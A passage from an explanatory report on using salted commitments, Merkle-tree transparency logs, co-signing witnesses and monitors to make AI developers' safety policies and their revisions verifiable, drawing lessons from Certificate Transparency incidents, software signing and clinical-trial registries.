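with i and n written at a fixed length. It then combines these hashes in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, fixes every entry below it, and publishes the root. If the framework has 64 clauses, the developer can later reveal clause 12 by releasing its number, its text, its salt and six other hashes, 192 bytes in all, that connect it to the root. The other 63 clauses stay hidden. A regulator who receives the full text in confidence can check all of it against the same public root.

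Each clause needs its own salt because one of those six hashes is the hash of the neighboring clause. Without a salt, anyone could test guesses against it, and a redacted passage is often just a name or a number. Including the clause's position i and the total number of clauses n stops the developer from moving a clause to another position and lets readers work out how many clauses remain hidden.

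Selective disclosure can mislead readers, and the mathematics does not prevent this. A developer could reveal a clause promising to pause training and withhold the one with the exceptions. Readers would know that 63 clauses were missing, but not that one of them limited the promise. Requiring every clause to name any other clause that limits it would help, but someone would still have to see the whole document to confirm that the developer had followed the rule.

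### Committing to several versions, or never opening any

Binding prevents a developer from changing the text behind a commitment, but not from making several commitments to different texts. In the biology test example, it could publish one commitment to a threshold of 20 per cent and another to 60 per cent, wait for the model's score, and open only the one that made it look careful. With 1,000 commitments, it could do this for almost any threshold. Hiding makes the trick harder to spot, because outsiders can't tell that two unopened commitments contain different versions of the same sentence.

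The defence has to come from how the developer publishes its commitments. Each commitment should have a unique label, such as "biology threshold, version 1", and appear on one list that everyone sees. The developer should also have to open every commitment on the list. Carlini and colleagues did part of this. They listed all fifteen hashes in an appendix, sorted by kind of flaw, and promised to release every document behind them.

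The developer can also refuse to open a commitment. Dodis describes this advantage as inevitable in any exchange between two parties, since one can always walk away before the other learns the result. Kroll and colleagues consider two versions of the problem. The committer may have published a meaningless value that it could never open, or it may have destroyed or withheld what is needed to open a genuine one. If the promised date passes without an opening, everyone can see that the committer has misbehaved, but they can't tell which of the two it did.

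Their first answer is a legal remedy, under which an oversight body could punish the author and assume the worst about the missing file. US federal courts already have a similar power. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and meant to deprive its opponent of it, the court may presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party. For a safety policy, the equivalent would be to treat an unopened threshold as the laxest possible.

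Their other answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. The developer in the example could prove, when it published c, that it knew a salt and a completed sentence that together produced c, and that the sentence matched the public template with a number from 0.1 to 100.0 in the blank. This would rule out a meaningless commitment, but the developer could still refuse to open it a year later. To guard against that, it could leave the text and the salt with an outside party instructed to release them on a fixed date. Readers would then rely on that party to keep both secret until the date and then release them.

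Readers need to know when an opening is due. Carlini and colleagues gave a limit of 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reports a flaw to the affected party. But their list of hashes has no reporting dates, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a particular document is overdue.

### Earlier uses, from tax audits to retired models

Kroll and colleagues wrote about computer systems that make decisions about people, such as whose tax return to audit or who gets a visa. They wanted to guarantee "procedural regularity", meaning that an authority decides every case under rules it fixed in advance and applies consistently. The authority can't always publish its rules, because tax cheats, for example, would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. But if the rules stay secret, a corrupt official could pick a target and then write a rule that selects that person.

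Their design uses three commitments. The authority commits to the source code of its decision policy before it sees any cases. For each case, it also commits to the input and the outcome. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed input, produces the committed outcome. The public can check the proof without seeing any of the three, and a court can later order the authority to open them. An agency accused of discrimination could not show the court a neutral rule in place of the biased one it had used.

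Only part of this carries over to AI developers' policies. A developer can commit to a safety framework as easily as an agency can commit to source code. But proving that the policy was applied requires the policy to be a program that gives the same result whenever anyone runs it, and a sentence such as "we will deploy only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" is not such a program. The full design therefore fits narrow numerical rules, such as the biology threshold, much better than it fits the rest of a framework.

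In 2026, a forum discussion with Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had noticed the missing fine-tuning tests, covered commitments to AI companies' private logs of what is done by their agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. If a company regularly published hashes of its log, it could later reveal the entries about an incident and show that it had not rewritten them since publishing the hashes.

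The participants worried most about what the hashes might leak. If the company published one hash per agent run, competitors could learn how much AI labour it was using and how fast that was growing. A dip at night or at weekends might show how closely employees supervised the work. The company could add hashes of random strings as decoys. Or it could publish a signed value covering the whole log so far every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. This would produce about 1.7 million values a day, but they would all look alike.

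Another worry was that attackers would target the published hashes if the hash function ever failed. With proper salts, this is less serious than it sounds. A 32-byte hash cannot contain a company's logs, so an attacker could at most confirm a guess about them.

Publishing commitments on a fixed schedule would also suit internal policies, though at much longer intervals. A developer that published a commitment only when it changed a secret rule would reveal the date of every change. If it published one every Monday with a fresh salt, readers couldn't tell whether the policy had changed until the developer opened the commitments. They could then see in which week each change was made.

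A related proposal would let outsiders check that a developer still has the weights of its retired models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot check that it does. Under the proposal, a developer would register a hash of the weights when it archived them, then regularly post a short proof that it still had the file. Reposting the hash would not be enough, because the developer could keep the hash after deleting the weights.

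The developer therefore has to answer a new, unpredictable challenge each time. In a simple version, the challenger picks blocks of the file at random, and the developer returns them with hashes linking them to the registered value. If 1 per cent of the blocks were missing, 460 random picks would expose the loss about 99 per cent of the time. Under the proposal, the proofs must reveal nothing about the weights, which requires more complex mathematics. Storage would cost an estimated $10,000 per model over thirty years.

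Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the developer still has the file it registered, which could be all zeros. The proposal relies on an outside auditor to confirm at the start that the file is a real model. Policy texts need a simpler process. A commitment to a published version of a model spec or safety framework takes almost no effort to check, because any reader can keep a copy of the whole document.

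## Transparency logs and how they keep a history from being rewritten

Keeping a trustworthy history of every version of a document is harder than keeping a copy of one, because a developer could add a backdated version to its archive or quietly remove one. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, once posed a similar problem because they kept their own records of the certificates they issued. Engineers largely solved it with transparency logs, which are public lists whose operators can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

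### False certificates that their victims could not see

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that domain. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain. Before transparency logs, a domain's owner had no reliable way to learn that someone else had obtained a certificate for it.

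In 2011 an intruder exploited this through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, found that the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for Google's domains, which attackers used for weeks against about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. That certificate came to light only when someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

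The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so a log without suspicious entries did not prove that no other false certificates had been issued. A developer's archive of its own policies has a similar weakness, because the developer can alter it.

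### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system that puts the record of certificates outside the authority's control. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, published the first full specification through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. In its usual form, the process has five steps:

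1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a log a "precertificate" containing the details. If the details are wrong, the specification treats this as seriously as issuing a wrong certificate.
2. The log server immediately returns a signed timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority puts the timestamp in the certificate, and the website presents both to visiting browsers.
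4. The browser checks the log operator's signature and rejects any certificate without a valid timestamp.
5. The domain's owner, or a service working for the owner, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that the owner never requested.

The log does not prevent false certificates, and its operator does not look for them. A valid timestamp shows only that the domain's owner has had, or will soon have, a chance to notice the certificate. The owner might not look, or the authority might refuse to revoke it. But if the log operator is honest, an attacker who uses a false certificate against such a browser cannot keep it off the public record for longer than the merge delay.

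On 14 September 2015, Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a precertificate for google.com through its Thawte brand. Google had not requested it. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google found the precertificate in the public logs and that Symantec had created it during internal testing. It was for an extended validation certificate, a kind that Google's Chrome browser had accepted only with log evidence since that January.

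Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. The practice went back to April 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, although industry rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until 2014.

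Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of a certificate management company, used the logs to find 108 more improper certificates, as reported in TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*. The resulting investigation showed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set a timetable for ending trust in Symantec's old infrastructure, and Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. By late 2018 Chrome was showing a full-page error on sites that still used the old certificates. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus across browsers.

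The logs supplied evidence that Symantec could not dispute, but three years still passed between the first discovery and the full penalty. Logs also achieve little if nobody reads them. From February 2024 to August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. In iTNews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Fina said that staff had entered the wrong addresses during internal tests. Fina had routinely published the certificates in the logs. Yet Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders reported them, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

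### Proving that an entry is in the log

A log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure that would let a developer reveal one clause of a policy and prove that it belongs to the full policy. For example, a log might hold eight versions of a developer's safety framework, one per entry. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, the leaves of the tree. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, then pairs of the results, until one top hash remains. The digits in each name below show which entries the hash covers.

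```
                      T8
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
     / \       / \          / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

In the 2013 specification, the operator puts a zero byte before an entry and a one byte before a pair of hashes:

h6 = SHA-256(00 || entry 6)

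h56 = SHA-256(01 || h5 || h6)

Without these extra bytes, someone could join h5 and h6 into a 64-byte string and present it as an entry. Its hash would be h56, which is in the tree, so the false entry would pass the check.

The operator signs the top hash, T8, together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint. To prove that a particular text is entry 6, the operator sends three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The reader then works up the tree:

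1. Hash the text to get h6.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with T8 in the checkpoint.

If the two match, the text is in the log at position 6. This inclusion proof is 96 bytes long, and the reader does not need to see the other seven entries. To pass off a text it had never logged, an operator would have to find a different input with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

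Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. One proposal for logging an AI company's agents suggested publishing a value every 50 milliseconds. This would produce about 630 million entries a year, and a proof for a log of that size would need no more than 30 hashes.

A log of safety policies would be tiny by comparison. If twelve developers each issued ten versions a year, it would gain 120 entries, and anyone could download the whole list. Short proofs would be convenient, but the more important benefit would be a single order of entries that the operator could not rewrite.

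### Proving that nothing has changed

Ralph Merkle described hash trees in his 1979 thesis. Thirty years later, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach found an efficient way to prove that a larger tree contains all of a smaller one, unchanged and in the same order. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, this consistency proof was the key advance that made append-only logs practical.

Suppose a reader saved a checkpoint when the log had only six entries. Its top hash was

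T6 = SHA-256(01 || h1234 || h56)

The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends the reader h1234, h56 and h78. The reader first combines h1234 with h56 and checks that the result matches the saved T6. The reader then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with that, and checks that the result matches the new T8. If both checks succeed, the first six entries are unchanged.

Suppose the operator has edited entry 3, perhaps to soften a promise in an old version. The edit changes h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and T8. The operator has to send the reader one value for h1234. The original value reproduces only T6 and the altered value only the new T8, so no value passes both checks unless the operator can break the hash function. Deleting entry 3, or inserting a backdated version before it, fails in the same way.

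The operator could instead replace T8 and sign a different top hash for a log of eight entries. Anyone who held both checkpoints could then publicly prove the misconduct. The operator's only excuse would be that someone had stolen its signing key.

Consistency proofs are also short, with at most 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries. But someone must have saved an earlier checkpoint, just as someone must now have saved an earlier copy of a policy page to notice an edit. One checkpoint fits in a short email and protects every earlier version of every document in the log, so a reader who saved one in May could detect a change to a document they had never opened.

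An operator could still keep two complete trees and show them to different people, which is called a split view. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues expected readers to catch this by comparing checkpoints. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the revised specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until better protections exist. Newer logs rely on independent witnesses, who co-sign checkpoints.

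### Simpler logs for software

The tree is not specific to certificates. Laurie and colleagues note in the revised specification that the same mechanism could log "any form of binary data", given some rule about what may enter. *Transparency Overlays and Applications* (Chase and Meiklejohn, 2016) defines a general version that designers can add to any system, and builds it from digital signatures and a hash-based commitment to a growing list.

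A policy log would have more in common with the logs that software engineers have built since Certificate Transparency. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* recommends setting Certificate Transparency aside when learning about these newer logs, because its design has an extra complication. Authorities create the certificates, but other organisations run many of the logs. Browsers usually check a promise that a certificate will be included, which lets the authority issue it without waiting for the log to update. In the newer designs, the operator creates the entries itself, and the user's software checks proof that an entry is in the log. A company that revises a policy a few times a year can wait a few seconds for that proof.

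Valsorda's example of such a log in everyday use is the checksum database for Go, a programming language developed at Google. Go programmers build on modules, packages of code that other people publish online. Google runs a server that fetches modules and logs each version's module name, version number and a hash of its code. When a programmer downloads a module, the Go tool checks that the log contains an entry for exactly that code. Module authors don't have to sign anything or manage keys.

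If an author later publishes different code under the same version number, the new code's hash won't match the log, and the tool will reject it. In the same way, a policy log could expose swapped files, such as the nine that Zhu found.

Valsorda's keyserver, which lets users look up people's encryption keys by email address, converts every address to lower case and trims the spaces, because a user is unlikely to watch for entries under every possible spelling. A policy log would need one fixed name for each document for the same reason. Otherwise a developer could enter a revision under "RSP" while readers were watching "Responsible Scaling Policy".

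Valsorda's log also contains hashes of the keys instead of the keys themselves, because nobody can delete an entry without breaking the tree, and an abusive message in the log would stay there permanently. Hashes would suit policies too, since a developer may have to withdraw a passage that turns out to contain dangerous technical detail or someone's personal data. But a hash does not preserve the text. If Anthropic had logged hashes of all four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, outsiders could authenticate a copy of any of the three withdrawn versions, but they would first have to find one. Valsorda saves the original before adding its hash to the log, because outsiders could not tell whether a missing original had been lost or hidden.

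### Signed machine-learning models

Sigstore, created after the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, provides a log for open-source software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) extended it to AI models that anyone can download. Attackers have already uploaded malicious models to public sites, some under names that imitate those of well-known organisations.

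To sign a model with Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key and typically expires after about ten minutes. The publisher hashes the model's files, signs the hash, and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher posts with the model. The publisher can then discard the key, so there is no long-lived secret to steal.

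Even very large models are practical to sign. The largest model Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was about 2,276 gigabytes and took 32 minutes on a powerful machine. Hashing took almost all of that time, and signing and logging added less than a second. A 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds in total. A policy document is millions of times smaller than the Llama model, so computing time is no reason to leave one out of a log.

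A user who checks the proof knows that these are the files the account holder signed, and that the signature is on the public record. But as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, the signature gives no information about what the model does or how its publisher trained it. Every transparency log has a limit of this kind, because an entry proves only a narrow fact:

| Log | What an entry contains | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
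|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A certificate or precertificate, with the signatures linking it to a trusted authority | The authority signed it | Whether the domain's owner requested it |
| Go checksum database | Module name, version and hash | Google's server saw this code under this version number | Whether the code is safe |
| Sigstore for models | Hash, signature and short-lived certificate | The holder of a particular account signed these files | How the model behaves and what data went into it |
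| A possible policy log | Document name, version, hash and the developer's signature | The developer issued this text under this version number | Whether anyone follows it, and whether a different text exists elsewhere |

### Where the comparison with policies breaks down

Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers enforce it. IdenTrust, a certificate authority, once relied on a log that some copies of Chrome did not yet recognise. It reported to Mozilla that some customers got an error stating that Certificate Transparency was required, and that it fixed the problem within two hours. An authority that stopped logging altogether would soon have no website customers. A safety framework, however, opens in any PDF reader whether or not its developer has logged it, so a developer that skipped the log would lose nothing straight away.

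Browser requirements also affected what the logs revealed about Symantec. The google.com precertificate was for the only kind of certificate that Chrome then required authorities to log. Sleevi wrote that logging the other kinds would have given much greater insight into the problem and might have exposed it sooner. According to DigiCert, Chrome extended the requirement to those kinds in April 2018.

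Voluntary signing schemes have a discouraging record. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2 per cent of its models are signed, according to studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The main repository for Python software dropped support for one kind of signature after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires signatures before publishing a package. There are far fewer AI developers than software authors, so persuading a dozen of them is more realistic, but someone would probably still need to insist that they use a policy log.

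Certificates are also easier to judge than policies. Google knew which certificates it had requested for google.com, so it could recognise a false one without examining Symantec's operations. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable list of what the RSP ought to say. Anthropic writes the RSP, so any version it properly approves and logs is genuine, even if it is much weaker than the last.

Outsiders could still use software to flag two different texts under one version number, a posted file with no matching log entry, an effective date months earlier than its log entry, or a new entry that came without an announcement. These checks would work well for edited pages and backdated versions, but they would not catch an important omission from a list of changes, which was the most common problem in past cases.

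The developer is the closest equivalent to a domain owner, because it knows which changes it has approved. If the software that runs Grok had accepted only logged system prompts, the employee who changed the prompt in May 2025 would have had to create a public entry first, and a colleague watching the log could have spotted it. This requirement protects a company against its own staff and intruders, but gives the public less protection against a change that the company's leaders want.

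Developers would also control what goes into a policy log. Anyone can submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, because the issuing authority's signature shows where it came from. A policy log could work similarly if developers signed every document they published. A journalist who obtained a signed but unlogged version could then submit it, and the developer could not easily deny having issued it. An unsigned PDF would be much weaker evidence, since anyone could have made it.

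Policies could be logged without the AI developers' cooperation, much as code is in the Go checksum database. Google logs what its server downloads, and the programmers who wrote the code need not take part. A university or nonprofit could fetch each AI developer's policy pages every day and log the hashes. Each entry would record that the operator received a given file from a given address on a given date, and readers would have to trust the operator about that. Matching hashes from several independent operators would be more convincing than a hash from one. Such a log could start immediately, but it could cover only public documents.

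A consistency proof shows that the operator has removed nothing from a transparency log, but not that every text was entered. Browsers close this gap for certificates by making unlogged ones nearly useless, but a company can still use an unlogged policy to guide its decisions.

A developer could close part of the gap by declaring that no version of a policy takes effect inside the company until it is in the log. Staff could then refuse to follow a text that came without an inclusion proof, as a browser would. Under this rule, Anthropic's updated policy on reporting breaches would have needed a log entry, even if only a salted hash, before staff could use it in February 2026. Outsiders would have known that a new version existed weeks before they could read it.

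## Witnesses and monitors, and who would read the log

Consistency proofs stop the operator of a transparency log from rewriting entries that someone has already seen, but the operator can still keep two logs and show them to different people. Witnesses address this by co-signing checkpoints. Consistency proofs also don't ensure that anyone reads the entries, which is the job of monitors. For AI policies, monitors are harder to find than witnesses.

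### How a split view works

Suppose a developer runs the log for its own safety framework. The log has seven entries, and the developer wants to show a regulator a stricter version 8 than it shows its staff.

1. The developer builds two trees that share the first seven entries and differ in the eighth.
2. It signs a checkpoint for each tree.
3. It gives the regulator the strict text with a proof from one tree, and the staff the weaker text with a proof from the other.
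4. It adds every later version to both trees, so it can always prove to each group that the log they know has only grown.

Every proof is valid, so neither group can detect the deception alone. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, point out that an operator can always do this if each reader communicates only with the operator. The groups would expose it by comparing their signed checkpoints once, because both checkpoints cover eight entries but have different top hashes. But systems for making such comparisons routinely had rarely gone into use, which Meiklejohn and colleagues blame on designs that needed changes to the internet's infrastructure, messages between many participants, or a blockchain.

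A split view of a public web page with thousands of readers would probably not last long. The risk is greater when only a few parties receive a document, or when the operator needs to fool only one monitor.

### How witnesses prevent one

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that readers should reject an authority's statement unless independent witnesses have also signed it. An attacker who had stolen the authority's key would then also have to control enough witnesses, or show the false statement to honest ones and risk exposure. Readers can check the signatures without contacting anyone, so the protection works even if the attacker controls their internet connection. In tests, the system collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, though a policy log could work with ten.

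Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for newer logs, co-signing has four steps:

1. The log operator sends the witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the stated size with its own record.
3. It checks the proof. If the log has not grown, the top hash must be identical to the old one.
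4. It saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature that includes the time.

A witness that had signed the regulator's checkpoint would therefore refuse to sign the staff's, which has the same size but a different top hash. It could keep the rejected checkpoint as evidence because the operator signed it. The witness does not read the entries and needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log. Co-signing added less than a second to each update of Valsorda's keyserver log.

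WhatsApp already uses an outside company in a similar way. Its directory lists users' public keys, and anyone who secretly replaced a key could intercept messages. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that WhatsApp sends each new version of the directory to Cloudflare. Cloudflare checks that the version follows the previous one, then timestamps and signs it. It later recomputes the change to the tree, which takes longer. Cloudflare sees only hashes of people's contact details, so it can confirm that WhatsApp has kept one consistent directory but not that a key belongs to a particular person.

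### How many witnesses are enough

An operator could still send its two checkpoints to different witnesses. Readers therefore need a rule, such as accepting a checkpoint only if k of n named witnesses have co-signed it. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signed checksums, Möller worked out how strict the rule must be.

Honest witnesses will sign only one of the two trees, while dishonest ones will sign both. If d of the n witnesses are dishonest, the two trees can collect at most (n − d) + 2d = n + d co-signatures between them. Each tree needs k, so a split view succeeds if

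n + d ≥ 2k, which is the same as d ≥ 2k − n

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses an operator needs for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |

Under the 3-of-10 rule, the operator can send each tree to a different set of three witnesses. Valsorda gives the rule as an example for logs that must keep running through many outages, and adds that monitors would then need co-signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses. Any eight must include at least one of any three, so at least one witness would have had to sign both trees.

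Dishonest witnesses can also block a log by refusing to sign. Möller found that k must be more than two-thirds of n to withstand both kinds of attack from the same witnesses. The smallest group that can tolerate one dishonest member therefore has four witnesses and requires three signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues proved a matching result, assuming that everyone relies on the same set of witnesses. If a regulator trusted only American witnesses and a campaign group trusted only European ones, an operator could give them different logs without corrupting any witnesses.

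Who runs the witnesses matters as much as how many there are. Valsorda's keyserver required two of three witnesses, run by a team at Google, the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, which also ran the log. One dishonest witness is enough to defeat a 2-of-3 rule, so Geomys could in principle have produced a split view without help. That hardly matters in a demonstration, but an AI developer that ran both its log and one of three witnesses could do the same.

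Witnesses may also fail together. On the Sigsum list, Dahlberg (2025) suggested an 8-of-15 rule for one log. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log would need only one compromised witness, but still thought the rule a reasonable start. The easiest attack on the witness devices was probably a malicious software update, which could compromise all fifteen as easily as one. Witnesses for AI policies might share a funder or a government as well as software. A university, a regulator, a foreign nonprofit and a rival developer would make a better group than four nonprofits that all depend on the developer's donations.

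Recruiting witnesses should take little effort. The Witness Network keeps a public list of logs, which participating witnesses add automatically. But much of this infrastructure is new. In April 2026, Google offered witnesses only for development and staging, and was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users that they may well encounter bugs.

### Old checkpoints

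Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) explains that an operator can also deceive a monitor while keeping a single, consistent tree. Suppose the developer adds a weakened policy as entry 9 and shows its staff a properly co-signed checkpoint for nine entries, but keeps sending the monitor last month's checkpoint for eight. Every signature is genuine, so the monitor concludes that nothing has changed.

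Timestamps solve this problem. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a timestamped co-signature on a checkpoint to mean that the checkpoint was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for that log at the stated time. A monitor can reject any checkpoint whose co-signatures are more than, say, two days old. The operator can't get a new co-signature on the old checkpoint from a witness that has already signed one with nine entries.

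A log that rarely changes must collect new co-signatures even when it has no new entries, because otherwise monitors could not distinguish a month without changes from a hidden revision. Valsorda's log collects new co-signatures once a day. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring code did not check the timestamps, and the fix took about 15 lines.

A witness that never saw the ninth entry can still co-sign a log of eight, so monitors again need enough co-signatures to overlap with everyone else's. The designers of the witness protocol have not settled how monitors should get the extra co-signatures. One monitoring tool, documented in Debian's *sigsum-monitor*, is unfinished and does not verify co-signatures.

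### The check that people skip

"Verifying a log" can mean any of four checks, according to Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article from a project that builds software for such logs:

1. A particular entry is in the log.
2. A new checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones.
3. All users see the same entries.
4. The entries themselves contain no evidence of wrongdoing.

The first three checks test the operator's conduct, and anyone can run them on any standard log with free software. The fourth is the reason for having a log, but people often forget it because the log seems verified once the cryptographic checks pass. It also takes more work, since someone has to understand what the entries mean and write new software for each kind of log. Transparency.dev compares a log that nobody reads to shop security cameras that nobody watches, which may help explain a theft later but won't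 prevent it.

Anyone can check the Go checksum database for two hashes under one module version, but a policy log would need several kinds of reader:

- Anyone could run software to find reused version numbers and backdated entries.
- The developer's security staff should watch for entries that the company never approved.
- Only people with access to an internal policy, such as staff or a regulator, could judge an entry that contains nothing but a salted hash of it.
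- For public texts, someone would have to compare the old and new versions and decide whether the developer's list of changes was fair.

The last job is hard to automate because it depends on knowing which promises mattered. Steven Adler, for example, who caught OpenAI's missing fine-tuning tests, had worked on safety at the company. METR would be a strong candidate for the job. It published a survey of companies' frameworks in August 2024 and has since updated it, but the survey covers what the frameworks have in common, not every revision as it appears.

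### Who watches AI policies now

Watchtower is the closest thing to a monitor for safety frameworks. On this website, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts Watchtower's recent findings into cases of evading, ignoring and changing the rules. The evading and ignoring cases concern companies' conduct under their policies. The main case of changing the rules is Anthropic's, which involves two documents.

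Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers this text much thinner than the RSP, which remained voluntary and lost its central pledge in February 2026. The RSP contained the detailed promises, but only the Frontier Compliance Framework had legal force. Someone had to read both documents to discover this, because even a perfect version history of either one would not have shown it.

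Watchtower also tracked xAI's framework. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The log has no entry for a missed deadline, so a monitor also needs a list of what each company has said it will publish.

Gallagher argues for stricter outside standards, and companies may dismiss Watchtower's findings as advocacy. With authentic copies of both texts, a sceptical reader could check a claimed change without trusting either the Midas Project or the company.

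Open Terms Archive saves the terms and policies of online services and records how they change. Its collection for major generative-AI providers has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025, using a server in Bremen. Researchers at the University of Bremen reuse the data in a long-term archive of platform policies. The collection is meant to show how providers regulate the use of their products, so it is better suited to catching edits like OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use than changes to a safety framework.

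An older Open Terms Archive collection was much larger, with 141 documents from 48 services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started it in September 2023 for a research project, and volunteers took it over when the project ended. It stopped tracking on 1 December 2025. Both collections include a call for volunteers to fix tracking that has failed and to write short memos explaining important changes. Downloading the texts is easy to automate, but people are still needed to keep the tracking working for years and to explain the changes.

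### What a log adds to saved copies

Independent copies of a public document already expose edits to it. Zhu's nine replaced files and OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use were both discovered without a transparency log. If several unrelated archives hold the same old text, few people will doubt that it is genuine, so a log is worth the trouble only if it offers something more.

One addition is the developer's signature, without which the developer could call a saved copy a draft or an archiving error. A signature helps only when the developer disputes the wording. In the best-known cases since 2024, companies argued about what a change meant and did not deny what the old text had said.

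A log also numbers every text that the developer enters, so a reader can tell that no other entry came between entries 8 and 9. An archive that visits twice a day can miss a text that was online for three hours, so its copies cannot show that no other version existed between visits. However, an archive could still catch a page that the developer had changed without logging it.

Co-signed checkpoints also let readers confirm that they have all been shown the same list. A website can display different text in different countries, and a server in Bremen records only what a visitor from Germany would see. Readers would still have to compare the page they see with the log. A browser extension already makes a similar comparison for WhatsApp's web version, checking the hash of the running code against one that Cloudflare holds (Meunier and Galicer describe it briefly). A similar extension could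 check policy files.

A log helps most with unpublished texts, which it can record as salted hashes but outside archives cannot copy. It would add little for the current RSP beyond convenience and a signature, because many people download that policy on the day it appears.

Archives keep the full text of a policy, need no cooperation from the developer, and can also cover related announcements and web pages. An archive could also act as a witness. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a witness to attach further statements to its signature, for example that it has copied the whole log. A university archive could therefore co-sign a policy log and state that it holds the text behind every public entry.

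### Clinical-trial registries, a public record that few people check

Medicine has long had public records of promises that researchers might later want to change. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, the measurements used to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Otherwise they could measure many things and report only those that turned out well. They may change the outcomes later if they disclose the change and their reasons in the published paper. AI developers do something similar when they revise a policy and list the changes.

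*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether anyone was enforcing this. The team chose five leading medical journals listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting guidelines that require disclosure, and examined all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, one researcher compared the paper with the outcomes specified before the trial began, a second checked the work and a senior colleague repeated it. The team counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it. They then sent the journal a letter about every trial with undeclared discrepancies.

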